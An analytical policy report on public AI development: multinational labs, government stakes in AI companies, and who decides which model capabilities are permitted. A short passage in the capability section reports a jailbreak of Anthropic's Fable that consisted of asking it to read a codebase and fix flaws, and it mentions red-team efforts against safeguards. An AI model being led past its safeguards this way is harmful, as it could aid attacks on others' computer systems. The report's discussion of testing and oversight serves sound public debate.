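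Their alternative is a "Public AI Company" that would combine existing efforts in Canada, Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, France, Britain and other middle powers. Each country would nominate a company, such as Mistral, or a public laboratory, such as the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. These organizations would share chips, carry out the first large round of training and sell the result as one product. Each would then adapt the model to its country's language and culture and own its version, much as airlines own the planes they buy from Airbus.

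The brief names no host and no total budget. It proposes starting with a trial in which ten people would spend three months building a product from existing open models, using about $150,000 of computing time. At that price, almost any laboratory could try it without a minister's approval. The trial would show whether the partners can work together, but little about whether their governments would later pay billions for training.

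For permanent funding, Tan and colleagues suggest that national bodies could operate as public utilities. A regulator typically lets a water company charge enough to cover its costs and earn a fixed return on its pipes:

allowed revenue = running costs + depreciation + (allowed return × value of assets)

The proposal would let an AI utility recover its investment in two or three years, because models become obsolete faster than water pipes. A gigawatt of compute includes $24 billion of servers and networking. Writing that off over three years with a 6 per cent return would add $8 billion of depreciation and $1.4 billion of return to users' bills in the first year, before running costs. A water company can collect such charges because its customers cannot switch supplier, but an AI utility's customers could switch to ChatGPT, so taxpayers would probably have to cover the shortfall.

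The same problem limits the comparison with Airbus. In the 1960s, airliners had few buyers, and many were national airlines, so governments could arrange orders. The authors acknowledge that AI has a much larger and more scattered group of customers. Governments could still promise to use the public model in their own services, which would give it some dependable income.

### Alliances with and without the United States

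*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) argues for a partnership that excludes the United States and China. Its 29 authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and several people at Oxford. The partnership would be made up of "AI bridge powers", countries with strengths in AI but too few resources to stay at the frontier alone. The paper argues that these countries will otherwise have to depend on American or Chinese models or do without the best ones. It rejects the cheaper option of adapting open-weight models because the authors expect governments to stop companies from publishing the most capable ones.

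The proposal leaves the choice of members to the founders and calls for a few core sites, fewer than the number of countries. Members could contribute money, chips, data or staff, and their rights to use the models could depend on how much they gave. The founders would also decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or publish the weights, though the proposal assumes licensing as an illustration.

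Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a partnership led by the United States that would include the leading AI companies and allies such as Britain, the Netherlands, France, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. Governments would commit in advance to buying the next generation of chips, use them to train one frontier model as a pilot, and pay for a larger round only if the pilot went well. The machines would be in the United States, protected by its security services. Allies would either use the model over the internet or receive its weights through licensed bodies in their own countries, and inspectors would monitor those bodies.

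The US government would make the final decisions after consulting the others. Belfield compares this to the Joint Strike Fighter, the American-led programme that produced the F-35 warplane, in which allies share the costs but the United States has first access. An ally could withdraw but would leave behind the data centre it had helped to pay for. Its position would resemble Britain's in the Manhattan Project, except that the partners would agree the terms beforehand.

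Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, outlined a more inclusive version in December 2024. Many countries and companies would pool their resources in a single civilian project, possibly spread over several sites, to develop AI securely and for everyone's benefit. His proposal gives a general direction, with less detail than the other four plans.

| | CERN for AI | Airbus for AI | Bridge-power blueprint | US-led partnership |
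|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | €30–35 billion over three years | $150,000 of computing time for a trial, no total | No total | No total, likely hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030 |
| Members | EU and close partners, Britain, Switzerland, Canada | Ten named middle powers and others | Founders to decide, without the US or China | The US, its allies and companies |
| Host | One research site, up to five computing centres | National bodies in each country | A few core sites | The US |
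| Output | Trustworthy general models and applications | A commercial model and service | Frontier models | Frontier models |
| Weights | Published, licensed or kept, depending on danger | National bodies own their adapted versions | Founders to decide, probably licensed | Kept centrally or licensed to national bodies |

### Whether the money would be enough

The CERN for AI is the only one of these plans with a full budget, and private companies have already exceeded its planned scale. Its €25 billion for data centres would buy about three-quarters of a gigawatt of capacity, against the 5 or 6 gigawatts forecast for each of the two leading companies. Abecassis and colleagues underestimated how fast costs would rise. They took the cost of the leading computing cluster in 2025, $3 billion, and multiplied it by 1.9 for each following year, the average growth since 2019, to get $20.6 billion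 for 2028. They warned that their figures were unreliable and cited much higher forecasts by others. The largest sites, at close to a gigawatt, already contain equipment worth about $20 billion.

Supporters reply that a latecomer can spend more cleverly. Petropoulos et al. and Abecassis et al. both cite DeepSeek, which came close to the leading American models with far less money. They want public laboratories to pursue methods that private companies neglect, especially ways to make models reliable enough for hospitals or power grids. If one of these methods worked, customers might choose the public model even if it were less capable. But DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence for a public laboratory than it first appears, because DeepSeek was a small private company that could act quickly, and its methods were soon available to competitors with far more chips.

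The blueprint's claim about talent has a similar weakness. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The figure includes people who left home long ago and now have well-paid jobs in California, so it is weak evidence of how many would return.

### Money spread by country

Governments that pay for a joint project usually want some of the money spent in their own countries. The European Space Agency formally aims to place contracts in each member state in proportion to its contribution, which keeps members paying but can send work to weaker suppliers. In the EU, the same demand has split public AI computing among several countries. According to Juijn and colleagues, the eight EuroHPC supercomputers had some 32,000 AI chips between them in 2024, while Microsoft alone was aiming for 1.8 million by the end of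 that year.

The plans try to contain the problem in different ways. Tan and colleagues rule out permanent national quotas, would begin with no more than four laboratories, and want a planned shutdown if the company fails. They cite Gaia-X, a European cloud project that stalled amid infighting, as a warning. Petropoulos and colleagues would concentrate sensitive work at the centre but let other programmes distribute grants and computing centres around Europe, so that more countries benefit. This is probably realistic, since a parliament will not pay for long if all the jobs are abroad, but part of the budget would be spent on winning political support instead of on research.

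### Dependence on foreign chips

All of these plans rely on chips designed by American companies, mainly Nvidia. Abecassis and colleagues admit this only in their notes, where they say they assumed continued access to such hardware in their calculations. A partnership would therefore still need American permission to expand, even if it was meant to free its members from American models.

Dependence on a rented model is more urgent than dependence on a supply of new chips, however. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. A hospital or ministry that rents a model can lose it overnight in this way. A public developer that lost access to new chips could keep running its model on the ones it had, unless someone could disable them remotely, and would have a few years to find a solution. That time may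 be valuable to a government even if it never gains full independence.

The allies also have some leverage. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that advanced chip factories require, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the advanced chips. Belfield suggests that allies could threaten to put these resources into a project without the United States. He doubts that the threat would be credible, because the East Asian countries rely on American military protection.

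### A new developer or an inspection agency

Some people who worry about AI safety object to all of these plans because each would add another developer to a race that already encourages companies to cut corners. Petropoulos and colleagues hope for a "race to the top" in which a careful public laboratory sets standards that others follow. Abecassis and colleagues add that a partnership without shareholders would be under less pressure to release models early. But they also promise member countries stronger armed forces and more competitive industries, and ministers who have paid for those would probably press for quick releases too.

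A joint project can avoid adding another competitor to the AI race if it absorbs the existing ones. In the later stages of Belfield's plan, chip makers would sell their newest chips first, and perhaps only, to the partnership, so private companies would have to join it or work on smaller models. He judges that such a project would be safer and less threatening to rivals than one run by a single company or country, but also the least feasible of the three. He presents this ranking as a contribution to an open debate. His plan would concentrate control of frontier AI in perhaps a single American-led organisation that excludes China, which would give China a strong reason to keep racing.

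The main alternative is an agency that inspects other developers' laboratories, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Belfield also proposes such an agency, which would harmonise national safety rules and eventually audit data centres. Under a companion treaty, only countries that accepted the agency's rules could import the most advanced chips. The IAEA's regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, about a twentieth of the annual cost of one gigawatt of compute. On a similar budget, an AI agency could examine every frontier developer in the participating countries.

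Defenders of a laboratory answer that inspectors need people who know how to build frontier models, and that safety research requires large models. The first argument is weaker, because Britain's AI Security Institute, which Petropoulos and colleagues praise for hiring quickly, tests the leading models without training rivals to them. But an inspection agency would need the consent of the United States and, to cover the whole frontier, of China, while a group of middle powers could build a laboratory without the consent of either.

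An inspection agency would do more for safety than a new laboratory if the major powers accepted it, since most dangerous models will come from companies that the laboratory does not control. But the agency would not give a country its own model. Governments that fund a laboratory mainly for independence should therefore not count it as their contribution to safety. They could afford to fund an inspection agency as well.

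### The plans at the end of 2026

The European Commission has used the CERN name loosely. In 2018, Morten Irgens and Holger Hoos, who later co-wrote the bridge-power blueprint, helped to found CLAIRE, a network of European AI researchers that called for a central research facility on CERN's scale. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen took up the comparison in 2024, proposing a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. In February 2025, she described the planned AI gigafactories as "akin to a CERN for AI". But the gigafactories will mostly sell computing time, whereas CERN has its own scientists and engineers and a research programme that its members choose together.

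The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which seven European countries launched in Paris on 2 December 2026, comes somewhat closer. The French presidency called the launch historic in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). EFAI is a non-profit research laboratory that will receive time on public computers and €800 million from private partners over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at more than €1 billion and the expected start in the second quarter of 2027.

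The private contribution is €160 million a year, about 2 per cent of the annual cost of a gigawatt. Even €1 billion over five years, or €200 million a year, would be a fiftieth of the yearly spending that the Centre for Future Generations proposed. EFAI can test new ideas on that budget, but it cannot train and serve a model that competes with the leading ones.

The next day, eight large European companies made a separate pledge to work together on AI projects, as Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* reported. The French president and the Dutch prime minister announced the initiative together. Neither plan has the long public commitments that kept CERN going when members left. If EFAI's €1 billion includes the private pledges, companies will supply most of its money, and the states will mainly contribute computing time.

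## Public shareholdings in existing AI companies

A government can also become part-owner of existing frontier AI companies. As a shareholder, it can influence models that people already use without its own chips or researchers. Its influence depends on the votes its shares carry and on which decisions shareholders can vote on.

Buying the shares at market prices would be extremely expensive. Senator Bernie Sanders's office valued a 50% stake in the largest American AI companies at $7 trillion, about as much as the federal government spends in a year (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, 2026). American politicians have therefore looked for ways to get shares without paying the market price. Sanders would require companies to hand them over as a tax, OpenAI has offered to donate some, and President Trump has obtained them in exchange for federal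 grants.

### Half of every large AI company

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate on 18 June 2026. A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned investment fund, such as those in which Norway and Alaska invest their oil revenue. The bill calls AI a public resource because it derives its value from books, computer code, conversations and other things people produced over generations. It concludes that the public should share in the wealth.

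The tax applies to any corporation or partnership whose AI business takes in more than $200 million a year. Anthropic now takes in that much in a little over a day. An AI business can mean data centres, the chips and other hardware inside them, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia and the large cloud companies would therefore pay the tax, as would OpenAI and Anthropic.

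Each company would issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held 50 per cent of every class of the company's stock. This would double the company's number of shares, and it would receive nothing for the new ones. An investor who owned 10 per cent of the company would then own 5 per cent.

Sanders's office describes this as a one-time tax, but the company would also owe the Treasury one new share for every share it later issued to investors or employees. This keeps the public stake at half and makes raising money more expensive. Suppose a company worth V raises R from new investors. It is then worth V + R, and the Treasury owns half of that. The new investors will insist on shares worth the R they paid, so the older private shareholders keep what is left:

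(V + R) − (V + R)/2 − R = V/2 − R/2

Before the sale, the private shareholders had V/2, so every $10 billion a company raised would cost them $5 billion. Anthropic has raised $141 billion so far, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Raising the same amount again under the bill would shift about $70 billion from its private shareholders to the fund.

The bill has provisions against some forms of avoidance. A company that underpaid could owe the Treasury 60 per cent of its shares instead of 50. One that moved its headquarters abroad on paper would generally still count as American if its old shareholders kept more than half of it. The threshold is harder to defend, because a start-up whose receipts rose from $199 million to $201 million would go from owing nothing to owing half its stock, even if it was losing money. Investors would anticipate this and pay less for young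 companies well before they reached the threshold.

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, would require companies that also do other business to move their AI work into a separate company with its own directors within 90 days. Google would have to separate its Gemini models from its search engine, and Nvidia its AI chips from its gaming chips. Under the bill, an entity with another kind of business could also not hold the AI company. Read literally, this would prevent Microsoft from owning both Office and a stake in OpenAI.

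Ninety days is very little time for this. The American telephone monopoly AT&T had almost two years to break itself up after it agreed to do so in January 1982. The split would also cut Google's researchers off from the advertising revenue that pays for much of their compute, just when raising money from investors had become more expensive.

### The $1,000 dividend

According to Sanders's office, the fund could begin by paying out 5 per cent of its value each year. On $7 trillion, that is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of some 340 million Americans. The bill also mentions health care, education and housing as uses for the money, but paying everyone $1,000 would leave almost nothing for them.

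The fund would receive shares rather than cash, and the bill states that no distribution may require the fund to sell them, so the money for distributions would have to come from dividends. Companies pay the same dividend on every share of a class, and private investors would own the other half of the shares. To give the fund $350 billion a year, the companies would therefore have to pay out $700 billion, about ten times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate.

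Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter, and OpenAI's was far larger. Anthropic did better earlier in the year, and Mowshowitz puts its cash flow for the first half at $3.9 billion. If the company had paid out all of it, the fund's half would have come to less than $6 per American. But it would have kept the money, because it has committed to spending hundreds of billions of dollars on compute.

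Chip makers and cloud companies are more profitable, so the fund would have some income. Large American companies pay average dividends of a little over 1 per cent of their market value. At 1.2 per cent, the fund would receive $84 billion a year, or about $250 a person. This is a quarter of the advertised benefit, though it would still be substantial.

The bill only says that distributions may not force the fund's managers to sell shares, so they could still choose to sell some, giving up votes in exchange for money. If they sold 5 per cent of the fund's remaining holding every year, its stake in each company would fall from 50 per cent to about 30 per cent after ten years.

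Congress would also have to approve every payment. The bill says that 5 per cent of the fund's average value is "authorized to be appropriated", which in American budget law means that Congress must still vote to spend the money. Payments can also vary widely. Alaska's fund, which the bill cites as a model, paid Alaskans $3,284 each in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the bill. That fund owns a broad mix of assets and can sell them, while the AI fund would hold shares in only one industry.

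Sanders's office says that if AI companies lost value, they would bear the losses instead of the government. The Treasury would have paid nothing for its shares, but the dividend would shrink, and people who relied on it would lose income. The bill forbids using the fund's money to rescue a failing company. Congress could still pay for a rescue from the ordinary budget, and it would have more reason to do so if the public owned half of the company.

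### Who would vote the shares

An Independent Commission for Democratic AI, housed in the Treasury, would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would appoint the commission's seven members with the Senate's consent, choosing each from a list. The Senate majority leader would supply the lists for the chair and for the members representing labour, AI expertise and public safety or national security. The Speaker of the House would supply the lists for the vice-chair, the expert in managing public funds and the privacy expert.

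No more than four members could belong to the same party. But a party that held the presidency and both houses of Congress would control every list and nomination, and could fill the other three seats with sympathetic independents. Members would serve five-year terms. The bill does not stagger these terms, so most of the first commission would probably leave at about the same time. If the courts upheld the limit, the president could dismiss members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

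The bill would also restrict commissioners' ties to the industry. They could not own shares in an AI company, have worked for one in the two years before appointment, or take a job with one for five years after leaving office. These rules are stricter than those for many American regulators, but they would exclude most people who have recently built a frontier model.

The commission would have five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition among AI companies, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The bill does not rank them, so the commissioners would have to settle conflicts between them case by case. For example, a new data centre might help a company stay solvent while harming the environment, and a faster release might help a smaller company compete while endangering the public.

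They would act mainly through directors. The commission would vote for as many of its own representatives on each board as its shares allowed. A director normally has to act in the interests of the company and its shareholders, but the bill would let the commission's representatives put the five goals first even where this cost the other shareholders money, and nobody could sue them for it. The commission would publish its votes every quarter and, once a year, a report on the positions it had taken on company boards.

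Another clause forbids the commission from voting its shares in competing companies in a way that coordinates how they compete. An owner of half of every AI company would have a reason to keep prices high, because a customer who left one company would usually go to another in which the owner had the same stake. For similar reasons, American law already generally bars one person from sitting on the boards of two competitors.

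The clause could also prevent the commission from doing what many supporters most want from it. Suppose the commission decided that no company should yet train a model that can attack computer networks without human help. If its directors opposed such training at only one company, the others would go ahead and take that company's customers. If they opposed it at every company, they would arguably be coordinating how the companies compete, because a model's abilities are much of what a developer sells. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share prospectus to mean that the company will not slow its development alone and thinks most such measures have to cover the whole industry. A public owner of half of each company is unusually well placed to arrange industry-wide measures, but the bill as written might make doing so illegal. An exception for safety decisions would help, though companies might then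 present price rises as safety measures.

### What half the votes can do

Fifty per cent of the votes is one vote short of a majority, which matters for some decisions. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, lists Delaware as its legal home, as do most large American companies. In Delaware, a merger or a change to a company's charter normally needs a majority of all eligible votes. With exactly half, the commission could block either one but not approve it alone.

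With half the shares, the commission would be stronger in elections for the board. Directors usually win by getting the most votes cast, and some private shareholders never vote. If the holders of 80 per cent of the private shares voted, they would cast 40 votes for every 50 from the commission, which would have about 56 per cent of the votes cast and could elect every director. At a company with a few large and determined investors, the private shareholders might all vote together and produce a tie.

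Sanders's office says the commission would use its shares to "block decisions that hurt the American people". Shareholders elect directors and approve mergers, but the board and managers make most decisions of that kind, such as what to train, when to release it and which customers to serve. The commission could stop a dangerous release only if the directors it appointed had enough seats, heard about the plan in time and understood it.

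### Founders with special shares

Some companies have arranged their shares so that even a majority owner cannot control them. Anthropic's prospectus sets out five classes of common stock but offers only one for sale (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the only share of another class, Class F. This share gives them 50.1 per cent of the voting power (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*), so someone who bought every share on offer could not outvote them.

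A government that acquired ordinary shares would be in the same position. If it held 5 per cent of them, it would have about 2.5 per cent of the votes, assuming all shares outside Class F carried equal votes.

The Sanders bill would get around this because it requires half of each class and overrides any conflicting company rule. Anthropic would have to issue a second Class F share to the Treasury. If the two shares split the 50.1 per cent, the Treasury would have 25.05 per cent from Class F and 24.95 per cent from its half of everything else, for exactly half of the votes. The founders would keep 25.05 per cent, plus the votes of any other shares they owned. If the charter gave 50.1 per cent to each Class F share, the total would be 100.2 per cent, and the charter would have to be rewritten.

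*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that a separate trust elects most of Anthropic's board. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule this trust. If the trust's power comes from a class of shares, the Treasury would receive half of that class too. But the bill covers only stock, so it would leave any contractual power in place. In that case, the commission could hold half the votes at Anthropic and still be unable to choose most of its directors.

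Popular AI argues that the founders' control might protect long-term research from investors who want quick returns. The same control would protect that research from a government that wanted a quick release for military or electoral reasons. Whether the public should want to end the founders' control depends on who is more likely to act in the public's interest, the commissioners or the founders, who are not accountable to voters.

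### OpenAI's offer and the federal portfolio

OpenAI has proposed a much smaller public stake. Its "Public Wealth Fund" would hold shares donated by AI companies and distribute the returns to citizens. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reported that the company discussed the idea with White House officials for more than a year and suggested giving between 1 and 5 per cent of its own equity. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*, cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also wanted the other leading AI companies to give 5 per cent each.

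Five per cent of a company worth $3 trillion is $150 billion, or about $440 for each American. If the fund kept the shares and they paid an average dividend, each American would get about $5 a year. For OpenAI's shareholders, giving up 5 per cent might be a reasonable price for political protection. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that the AI companies want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. A government with shares in OpenAI would lose money if it regulated the company severely or let it fail.

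Trump said on 5 June 2026 that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic was staying out of the plan, although the Sanders bill quotes the company in support of a sovereign wealth fund. Trump argued that a stake would make the American people rich (Hale, *'It would make 'em rich'*, 2026). Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) attributed his interest to profit more than populism. His advisers disagreed about what to do with the money. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use the shares for "Trump Accounts", investment accounts for children.

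The government already owns stakes in 41 private businesses, CBS News reported on 1 December 2026 (*The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*). Hillman (2026), in *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, counted 39 deals worth $27.7 billion between January 2025 and the end of July, 24 of them by the Commerce Department. Miners, chip makers and quantum computing companies are prominent among the holdings. No agency publishes a list, as Ehsan (2026) points out in *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*, so the public depends on journalists and research institutes to learn what it owns. The Sanders bill's quarterly record of votes would be a clear improvement.

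The best-known holding is the US government's 9.9 per cent stake in the chip maker Intel, which Trump announced in August 2025. *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* (Harrell, 2025) explains that for decades the government had supported companies with grants and tax breaks and generally avoided owning them. Intel described the stake as passive. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

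Documents from a shareholder lawsuit suggest that Intel had little choice. Primack (2026), in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, reports that a Commerce Department lawyer warned Intel's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The board's papers also record advice that "rejection will have consequences" and that the board should consider the value of a friend in the administration. Trump's leverage came from grants that Congress had intended to give without taking shares. The papers are Intel's own account, and the full meeting notes remain sealed. They still show how a government can press a company hard before it owns any shares.

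| | Sanders bill | OpenAI's offer | Intel stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public share | 50% of every class | 1–5% | 9.9%, plus rights to buy more |
| How the state gets it | A tax paid in new shares | Donation | In exchange for federal grants |
| Control | A commission votes and names directors | No voting terms made public | No board seat, votes mostly with the board |
| Use of the income | Payments and public services, if Congress agrees | Payments to citizens | No dedicated fund |

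### Shares compared with taxes and laws

Supporters of public shareholding want the public to get money from AI and to have a say over its dangers. Governments can already pursue both aims in other ways, so the case for shareholding depends on what it adds to them.

If the aim is to raise money, the government could tax AI companies' profits instead of holding their shares. The federal government already taxes corporate profits at 21 per cent, and it could set a higher rate for AI companies. Supporters of a fund can answer that a profits tax raises nothing from a company that reinvests everything it earns, even while its owners become very rich, whereas shares give the public part of that wealth from the start. But the public could spend that wealth only if the fund sold shares or the companies paid dividends. A fund that kept its shares to keep its votes would have to wait for dividends,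 much as the government would have to wait for taxable profits.

The government can also control AI companies through regulation. It did not need shares to impose the export controls that took two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026. A law can also bind every developer at once, which the Sanders commission might not be allowed to do. A public director could learn of a training plan months before a regulator and object while the plan was still easy to change. But a small passive stake like the one in Intel doesn't give the government a board seat, so it would be hard to justify as a safety measure.

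The US government's arrangement with Nvidia and AMD lends some support to the worry that a state shareholder would loosen the rules for its own companies. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* describes how the government lets them sell certain chips to China and receives part of the revenue. This gives the officials who decide whether a chip is too dangerous to export a financial reason to say it is safe. A fund that paid every voter $1,000 a year would create a much stronger incentive of this kind, because any law that reduced AI profits would also reduce voters' payments.

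Corporate tax also gives the government an interest in profits, and the government still regulates profitable industries such as banking and medicine. But taxpayers do not receive a cheque for their share of the banks' profits. The larger and more visible such a payment, the harder it would be for a politician to support a costly safety rule.

The most immediate objection to the Sanders bill is its effect on investment. A frontier developer needs tens of billions of dollars in new money, and existing investors would lose 50 cents for every dollar it raised. Supporters might welcome a slower industry, since Sanders wants the public to be able to "slow it down". But developers in other countries would not pay the tax, and a company that could not raise money would have less to spend on safety as well as on chips. Companies would also ask the courts to strike the law down. The US Constitution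 allows Congress to levy taxes but requires compensation when the government takes private property, and companies could argue that transferring half of a company is a taking rather than a tax.

### Taking over a whole company

Nationalisation would remove some of these problems. If the state owned all the leading developers, no private shareholder could object to a costly safety measure, and the companies would have no commercial reason to race one another. The state could also guard their model weights as it guards military secrets. People who expect AI to become as dangerous as nuclear weapons find it strange that private companies hold it at all.

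A government takeover would face severe practical obstacles. The leading developers, not counting chip makers and cloud companies, may soon be worth trillions of dollars, and the government would owe their owners compensation. A president could not easily seize them by decree. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman had no authority to take over steel mills during the Korean War without Congress. A developer's value also lies largely in its staff, who can resign. If the government took the model weights but lost the researchers, competitors would overtake its models within months.

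If a government owns half of an AI company, private managers and outside investors remain in place and could expose or resist political instructions. Full ownership removes that check and raises the fear of a single government AI. It also does nothing about foreign developers, so a state that nationalised its companies to end the race would still be racing other states.

### The position in December 2026

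Sanders's bill had no cosponsors when he introduced it in June, according to Fortune, and Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless both houses pass it first. Sanders or another member could then reintroduce it.

Chen's *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* (2026) reported that talks about a stake in OpenAI were unfinished in June. No deal had become public by early December, and by then Trump's attention had moved to Nvidia. White House officials wanted people to take his remarks about a stake in Nvidia seriously, but he had not proposed one to the company, and EconoTimes' *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* (2026) found no size, price or timetable. Primack expects such a deal to face scrutiny from both parties in Congress.

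Democrats may keep the policy if they return to power. According to *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (Mueller, 2026), progressives are already considering how to use the government's shares for their own aims after the 2028 election. Any stake that Trump takes in an AI company could thus pass to a successor with very different ideas about what the company should do.

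## Who decides which capabilities are permitted

A capability decision is a binding decision on which abilities a developer may train into a model, offer to users or include in a release. Companies make nearly all of these decisions themselves. A public owner would have to make them through officials, elected members or the representatives of several governments. The hard cases involve abilities that are both useful and dangerous, such as finding flaws in software, which helps a hospital repair its computers but also helps a criminal break into them.

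In June 2026, the US government made such a decision about two models it did not own.

### Nineteen days without Fable and Mythos

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models. The order applied inside the United States as well as abroad, including to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to switch the models off for everyone to be sure of complying.

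The order gave no technical details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak" (a way of getting a model past its safeguards) that consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic had a lot to lose, so its account calls for some caution, but the government published no account of its own. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold.

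In late June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Access returned the next day. Anthropic also promised to let federal authorities test its future frontier models before release, according to Bove (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

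On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, without waiting for an order. By 8 July, it had approval for a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the request carried an implicit threat after what had happened to Anthropic. Within a month, the government had controlled model releases by two leading companies.

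### Setting the threshold

The first step in deciding which capabilities to permit is to set a threshold. One possible rule would bar the general release of any model that can break into a well-defended company network without human help.

President Trump had signed an executive order on this subject ten days before the withdrawal. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of how well they can attack and defend computers. The threshold is also classified, and officials share it with developers "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable because a published test would tell attackers what the government fears and let developers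 train their models to pass. But a developer that isn't told the threshold cannot plan around it, and outsiders cannot check that officials apply the same one to every company.

A president or minister can set a capability threshold within days, and can relax it just as quickly for a favoured company. An independent agency usually has to publish a draft, answer comments and give reasons. This protects against favouritism but often takes more than a year, by which time developers have released several new models. A council of states is likely to be slower still. The members of a cooperative could agree on a threshold for their own model, but they would benefit from its capabilities while many of the attacks made with it would harm people outside the cooperative. A citizens' assembly, whose members are chosen by lot, hear evidence and deliberate, could decide how much harm is tolerable, but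 it would need engineers to turn its answer into a test.

### Testing the model

The executive order invites developers to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that 30 days may be too short to find the risks, and that the scheme has a gap if a major developer declines to take part.

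Longer tests would not remove the difficulty. Anthropic reports that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable's safeguards before its launch. A test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because the next tester may find a better way to ask.

Presidents, cooperative members and randomly chosen citizens all have to rely on technicians when deciding which capabilities to permit, so much depends on who employs those technicians. An agency can hire its own if it can compete with the developers' salaries. A council of states can borrow testers from its members, but the country that hosts the machines controls what the testers see. A cooperative could hire an outside firm, but a firm that wants the contract again has a reason to be lenient. At a public developer, the people who built the model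 know it best, but they may be under pressure from a minister who is waiting to announce it.

### Training, deploying and releasing

After the tests, whoever decides has to choose whether the developer may train the model further, offer it from its own servers or release the weights. These choices differ in how easily they can be undone. A developer can resume a paused training run and withdraw a model from its own servers within hours, as Anthropic did. It cannot recall weights people have already downloaded. It would therefore make sense to let a small group order a pause but require broad agreement to release weights.

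A single official can decide fast enough to stop an attack but may get little advice from people who disagree. An agency can also act fast if a law gives it emergency powers. A council of states or a cooperative would have to delegate urgent decisions to a standing board, because neither can gather all its members for every new version of a model. An assembly that meets for a few weekends could at most set conditions in advance.

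The executive order covers only part of this. The NSA director can classify a model while it is still in development, but no official can use the order to stop its training. The framework does give the government a say in which trusted partners get a model early, which can matter as much as the release date. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagines an administration secretly approving the Republican National Committee as a partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has shown that anything like this has happened, but outsiders cannot rule it out when the list is secret.

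### Hearing an appeal

The executive order includes a standard clause that gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, which leaves a developer without a procedure for contesting the NSA director's classification. The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos rested on export-control law, which exempts most decisions from the usual judicial review of federal agencies. Legion Legaltech, a company, challenged the order in court on 23 June. Anthropic negotiated instead, and its models were available again eight days after that lawsuit began. Courts rarely work that quickly, so an appeal against an urgent order mostly helps settle what the government may do next time.

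An independent agency can offer an internal appeal that is quicker than going to court, with the courts still available afterwards. A council of states may offer less recourse than a minister, because international organisations usually have immunity from national courts. Unless the treaty created a tribunal, a hospital that lost access to a jointly owned model might have nowhere to complain. Only members of a cooperative could challenge a decision at its general meeting. A citizens' assembly normally dissolves after its report, so it could not reconsider a decision.

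Who may appeal also affects the results. If only developers can appeal, judges will hear about models that officials wrongly blocked but seldom about those they wrongly approved. A fair procedure would also let some outside body, such as a consumer group or a state government, challenge an approval.

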